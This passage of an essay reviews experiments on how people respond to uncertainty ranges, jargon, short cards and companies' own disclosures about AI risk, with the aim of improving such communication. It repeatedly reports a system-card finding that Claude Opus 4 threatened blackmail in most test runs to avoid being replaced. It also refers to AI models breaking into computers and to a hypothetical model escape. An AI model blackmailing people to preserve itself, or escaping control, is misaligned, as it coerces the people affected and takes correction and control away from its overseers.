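| An explicit sentence | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range barely reduced trust in the source. The sentence containing "somewhat" reduced it more, perhaps because "somewhat" sets no limit on how wrong the number might be, whereas a range does. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but readers did not learn from it that the number was uncertain.

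The team then ran a version on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a story about unemployment answered questions. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the reported rate of 3.9% made the number seem slightly more uncertain (0.19) and had no detectable effect on trust in it or in the statisticians. In a larger experiment with 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023) found that adding a range to COVID-19 statistics slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in the source.

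These results are encouraging for a lab that wants to publish the margin of error on a test, but they are weaker evidence about publishing a range for the risk of catastrophe. Statisticians can narrow the range around an unemployment figure by interviewing more people. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% reflects doubt about which theory of AI is right, which a larger survey can't resolve. The statisticians also started with a good reputation, scoring over 5 out of 7 among BBC readers, while most Americans tell pollsters that they distrust the leaders of AI companies.

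People who already suspect a source may read a range differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies of environmental health risks in which 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. However, when van der Bles and colleagues used immigration figures, people who disliked immigration already trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

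They also found that doubling or halving the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, which seems to conflict with the climate study. But the Illinois volunteers had to give numbers, while the British participants rated their impression. Readers can probably use the width of a range when they have a reason to, and otherwise remember only that a range was given.

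### Jargon

Advice to avoid jargon is common, and the experiments mostly support it. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) gave 650 American adults paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and the rest read plain versions of the same length. Readers found the jargon versions harder to process, scoring them 4.57 out of 7 for ease, compared with 5.27 for the plain versions. Definitions that appeared when a reader moved the mouse over a term made no detectable difference to this score.

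People who found the text harder also resisted it more, saw more risk in the technologies and supported them less. This indirect effect on perceived risk was only about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Bullock and colleagues did not measure whether anyone understood the text, so their study is better evidence that jargon is unpleasant to read than that it prevents understanding. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports that jargon also made people feel less interested in science. It seems to use the same 650 people, so it is not independent confirmation.

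If the result about risk holds for system cards, plainer language would make the same facts seem slightly less dangerous, which would benefit a company launching a product. Somebody should therefore check that readers of a plainer card still recognise a serious finding as serious.

Jargon can also make a text more persuasive. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people and found that jargon made explanations harder to understand but could make them more satisfying. Readers assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in an incomplete explanation. An official reading a dense argument that a model is safe could easily make the same assumption. An easy remedy is to have readers first try to produce their own explanation, which in the experiments removed some of the undeserved appeal that jargon gave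 poor explanations.

The right amount of jargon also depends on where a text appears. *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon* reports a randomised experiment in which laypeople rated medical information from online forums. They found jargon-heavy text more credible in a forum for professionals and less credible in one that gave advice to patients. An expert who used little jargon seemed less competent but more honest and well-meaning. If readers judge AI companies similarly, technical language might make a system card more credible and a launch post less credible, even to people who understand neither.

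### Rewriting a sentence from a system card

Most of these results apply to a sentence in the card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that, even when the emails in the test described the new system as sharing Claude's values, "Claude Opus 4 still performs blackmail in 84% of rollouts" (a rollout is one run of a test). The table shows several ways to rewrite the main clause.

| Version | What it gains | What it loses |
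|---|---|---|
| "Claude Opus 4 still performs blackmail in 84% of rollouts" (original) | Researchers know exactly what Anthropic counted | Most other people don't know what a rollout is |
| "Claude threatened blackmail in 84 of every 100 test runs" | No jargon, and a count instead of a percentage | Readers may think that any test would give this result |
| "Claude usually resorted to blackmail in this test" | Very easy to read and repeat | "Usually" could mean 55% or 95% |
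| "Claude threatened blackmail in 84% of test runs (77% to 91%)" | Readers can see that the rate is an estimate | The range covers only chance variation between runs |
| "When its only alternative was to accept replacement, Claude threatened blackmail in 84% of test runs" | Readers learn the condition that Axios left out | It is longer, and has no range |

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) note in *Impact Assessment Card* that people who are uncomfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%", so the second version uses a count.

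The range in the fourth version is only an illustration, because Anthropic did not publish the number of runs. With 100 runs, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or seven percentage points either way. With 500 runs it would be about three. Neither range would warn readers about the larger uncertainty, which comes from the design of the test. In a related version, simply telling Claude not to use personal affairs as leverage brought the blackmail rate down to 37%. A careful reader of "77% to 91%" might conclude that the rate could not possibly be 37%, so a range can mislead people who would have been more cautious about a bare number.

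The condition in the last version is probably more useful than the range. One sentence can include both: "In a test where its only alternative was to accept replacement, Claude threatened blackmail in 84% of runs (77% to 91%)." This version is 18 words without the range and removes most of the jargon and ambiguity, but readers still can't learn from it how often Claude would do this outside the test.

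### Short cards and full reports

The best experiment on format does concern AI, though of a modest kind. Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page card for impact assessments, which set out the risks and benefits of one use of an AI system. They compared the card with a full report containing the same kinds of information, and recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to resemble the US population.

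Each participant received the card for one system and the report for the other. One system recognised supermarket customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. Participants then wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two members of the research team rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used.

| Readers | Email rating with the report | Email rating with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card | Preferred the card |
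|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| The public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

These effects are very large, at roughly 1.3 for developers, 1.2 for compliance experts and 0.9 for the public. Members of the public with the card scored higher than professionals with the report, although the professionals' task was slightly different.

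The scoring partly explains the size of the effects. A good email had to mention risks and mitigations, which the card lists side by side in a table, while readers of the report had to find them in its prose. A participant could score well by copying a few lines from the card without understanding them. The same team designed the card, wrote the report it was compared with, and marked the emails. The blind marking was a safeguard, but a test written by somebody else, with right and wrong answers, would be more convincing.

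A more serious limitation for frontier models is that the card and the report covered the same ground, so the experiment could not measure the effect of choosing what to leave out. A page has room for the main risks of a number-plate reader, but anyone condensing a 319-page system card to a page would have to omit important material. Even the supermarket card made some participants uneasy, and one developer suspected there was "something missing in the big picture".

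Bogucka and colleagues describe a study by Bracamonte and colleagues, who showed people without technical training shorter and longer versions of an AI model card. Readers judged the longer versions less understandable, though this was their own judgement rather than the result of a comprehension test. The short version slightly reduced how trustworthy the AI seemed. That reaction is reasonable if people take a short card as a sign that the company has little to show, but it gives companies a reason to publish long documents that readers find harder to follow.

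### Scientists, journalists and AI companies

Two recent experiments on AI randomly varied the messenger. The larger one, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), assigned 2,142 Americans to one of five groups. Four groups read a short positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100, and the fifth group averaged 8.5.

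| Message | Change when a scientist delivered it | Change when a journalist delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content mattered a great deal, but the messenger hardly mattered. The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. That result is probably due to chance, because with a dozen independent outcomes and no real effects, at least one would look significant 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²).

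The negative message also affected attitudes beyond the environment. It lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points and slightly increased support for regulating AI companies. So people who read about one kind of harm may become more pessimistic about AI in general. If a lab's warning about hacking is followed by questions about extinction, this may be part of the reason.

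The source of a safety disclosure may still matter. The journalist in this experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both messengers relied on the same authority. Neither had anything to gain from the message. A reader deciding whether to believe Anthropic about Claude has a much stronger reason to consider motives.

An experiment in Zhang (2026), *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, comes closer to this situation. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each viewed a mock post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, for 40 seconds. The post came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science influencer. The risk was either "visible" or "invisible", making 12 versions in all. Participants rated the information's credibility and their fear of AI, and reported their trust in AI and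 in science before and after reading.

Zhang has published the data and the design, but the accompanying description gives no results. The design alone shows what the experiment could detect. Each source had about 106 readers (635 / 6). The smallest difference between two sources that a study of this size would find 80% of the time is about

2.8 × √(2 / 106) ≈ 0.38

standard deviations. For a comparison within one type of risk, with about 53 readers of each source, it is 0.54. Most of the effects on trust in a source that van der Bles and colleagues measured were well below this. The experiment could therefore reveal a large gap between, say, scientists and AI companies, but a finding of "no difference" would mean little. With six sources there are also 15 possible pairs to compare, so one or two of them might differ by chance.

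Forcing people to look at the post for 40 seconds is a good way to study belief, because everyone has had time to read it, but it doesn't measure which posts people would have noticed. It is unclear how far the results would apply in countries where people have a different relationship with their government and its media. Including an AI company among the sources is a clear advantage over the American experiment, and repeating this design in the United States with several thousand people would not be very expensive.

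Both the author and the subject of a message can affect trust. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 Americans short news items about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. Some people read about AI and others about different scientific work. Those who read about AI trusted the advances less, especially in dating and least noticeably in medicine. But the two groups read about different inventions. The AI item on dating was about chatbot companions, which someone can distrust without distrusting AI in general.

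### Companies that reveal their own bad news

Lawyers have long advised clients to admit damaging facts before the other side reveals them, a tactic known as "stealing thunder". Experiments suggest it works. In 1993, Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle found that mock jurors judged a defendant less harshly when the defence disclosed the bad evidence first. In 2005, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people considered a company more credible if it broke the news of its own crisis, and that those who found it more credible thought the crisis was less severe.

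That second effect is good for a company's reputation but may be a problem for public safety. The facts of a break-in are the same whoever reports them. People who take it less seriously because the company was honest have good reason to think better of the company's candour, but not of its safeguards.

In 2003, Larissa Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams found that the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the defence had used it on them. AI companies have many critics, and those who call a warning a "marketing stunt" or "fear-mongering" are doing much the same thing. The experiment suggests that this could cancel the benefit of going first, even when the critics are wrong.

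These results probably don't carry over to every confession by an AI company. A defendant gains nothing from having a criminal record, apart from credit for admitting it. A lab that announces that its model can break into computers admits a danger but also advertises a capability. Readers tend to give more credit to a speaker who seems to be arguing against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when arguing for stronger law enforcement than for weaker.

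The results probably carry over best to admissions of carelessness, such as OpenAI's statement that its staff had seen warning signs in May, which made neither the company nor its models look impressive. They probably carry over least to the encryption announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI, which warned about an extraordinary mathematical achievement. Most disclosures fall in between. In its report on three break-ins by its models, Anthropic admitted that it had missed them for some time, but the report also showed that the models were capable of breaking in.

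An experiment could separate these motives. Researchers would write two versions of an incident in which a model escapes, either because it is highly capable or because someone left a port open. They would present each version as a disclosure by the company or by an outside evaluator. If readers discount only the company's account of the highly capable model, they are responding to the company's commercial interest. If they discount both of the company's accounts, they distrust the company in general.

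### Engagious's focus groups

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, reports on two rounds of focus groups, held on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The report does not include the number of participants or any scores.

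The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious describes a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that many participants were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

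That is a believable result, and it fits the common-sense idea that people are more impressed by something that has happened than by a prediction. But nobody randomly assigned people to the two scripts, and other things changed between the rounds:

- The August script openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*.
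- An argument that AI is "dehumanizing" replaced one that it makes people dumber, which had gone down badly because users did not think it applied to them.
- The news had moved on by two or three weeks, although most participants had still not heard of the break-in before the session.

The new script also changed both the messenger and the type of evidence, replacing a forecast by executives with an account of an event. Conservatives might have rejected the same forecast from a general or a pastor, or accepted the break-in story from Altman. The focus groups don't show how much each change mattered.

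Engagious writes that the "full extent" of the incident became known between the rounds, but the two most detailed reports came out on August 26, after the last session. Participants were horrified without knowing that about 700 agents had joined the attack. If anything, this suggests that a simple outline of a real event is enough to horrify people, and that the details METR established matter more to investigators than to the public.

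In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for such rules may not need to persuade anyone that extinction is a risk, though doing so would presumably help. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Liberals in the second round worried that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly.

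This research aimed to find a message in favour of safety rules, and readers should allow for that. The opposing script contained what Engagious itself calls "a wide variety of weak arguments", so its failure shows little about how well a good one would do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) has a similar political aim. It argues that raising public concern can change policy, citing past campaigns on civil rights, the climate and guns.

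Focus groups can show which words annoy people, and an experiment could then test the remaining messages. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a project whose methods included both group discussions and survey experiments on a nationally representative sample. The project involved 8,255 people in total, but it studied the social effects of AI rather than companies' disclosures.

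The question about liberals and conservatives requires a large sample. Researchers need about 390 people per script to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two scripts. To show that the difference between the scripts is 0.2 standard deviations larger among conservatives than among liberals, they need about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in total. Focus groups are far too small for this, but an online survey could easily recruit that many people.

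### Legislators and their staff

Almost all of these experiments used members of the public. The participants most like officials were the compliance experts who read about supermarket cameras, and they work for companies. Brooks and colleagues proposed a plain-language model card for policymakers and gave an example, but did not test it on anyone.

In a field experiment on AI policy published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information and others were generic. The stories were as effective as the expert information at getting legislators to click on links or sign up for an online seminar. This is good evidence about what legislators notice, but not about what they understood or believed. The emails also came from a think tank rather than a company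 selling an AI model.

Results from the public may not apply to politicians, who have stronger opinions and more practice at defending them. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues showed this in a 2019 study of nearly a thousand Danish local councillors. The councillors often misread simple figures about public and private services when the correct answer conflicted with their politics. Giving them more evidence made them rely more on their existing attitudes. If American legislators react the same way to AI, a longer system card could harden their positions instead of informing them.

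Access to policymakers is the main obstacle, especially in Congress. State legislators would be better subjects because there are about 7,400 of them and they have passed many of the new AI laws. If one in ten agreed to take part, researchers could show half of them the blackmail sentence from the Claude Opus 4 card and the other half a version that includes the missing condition. They could then ask both groups what Claude would have done with another way to avoid replacement. With about 370 legislators in each group, the experiment would probably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effect of jargon on how hard a paragraph feels to read.
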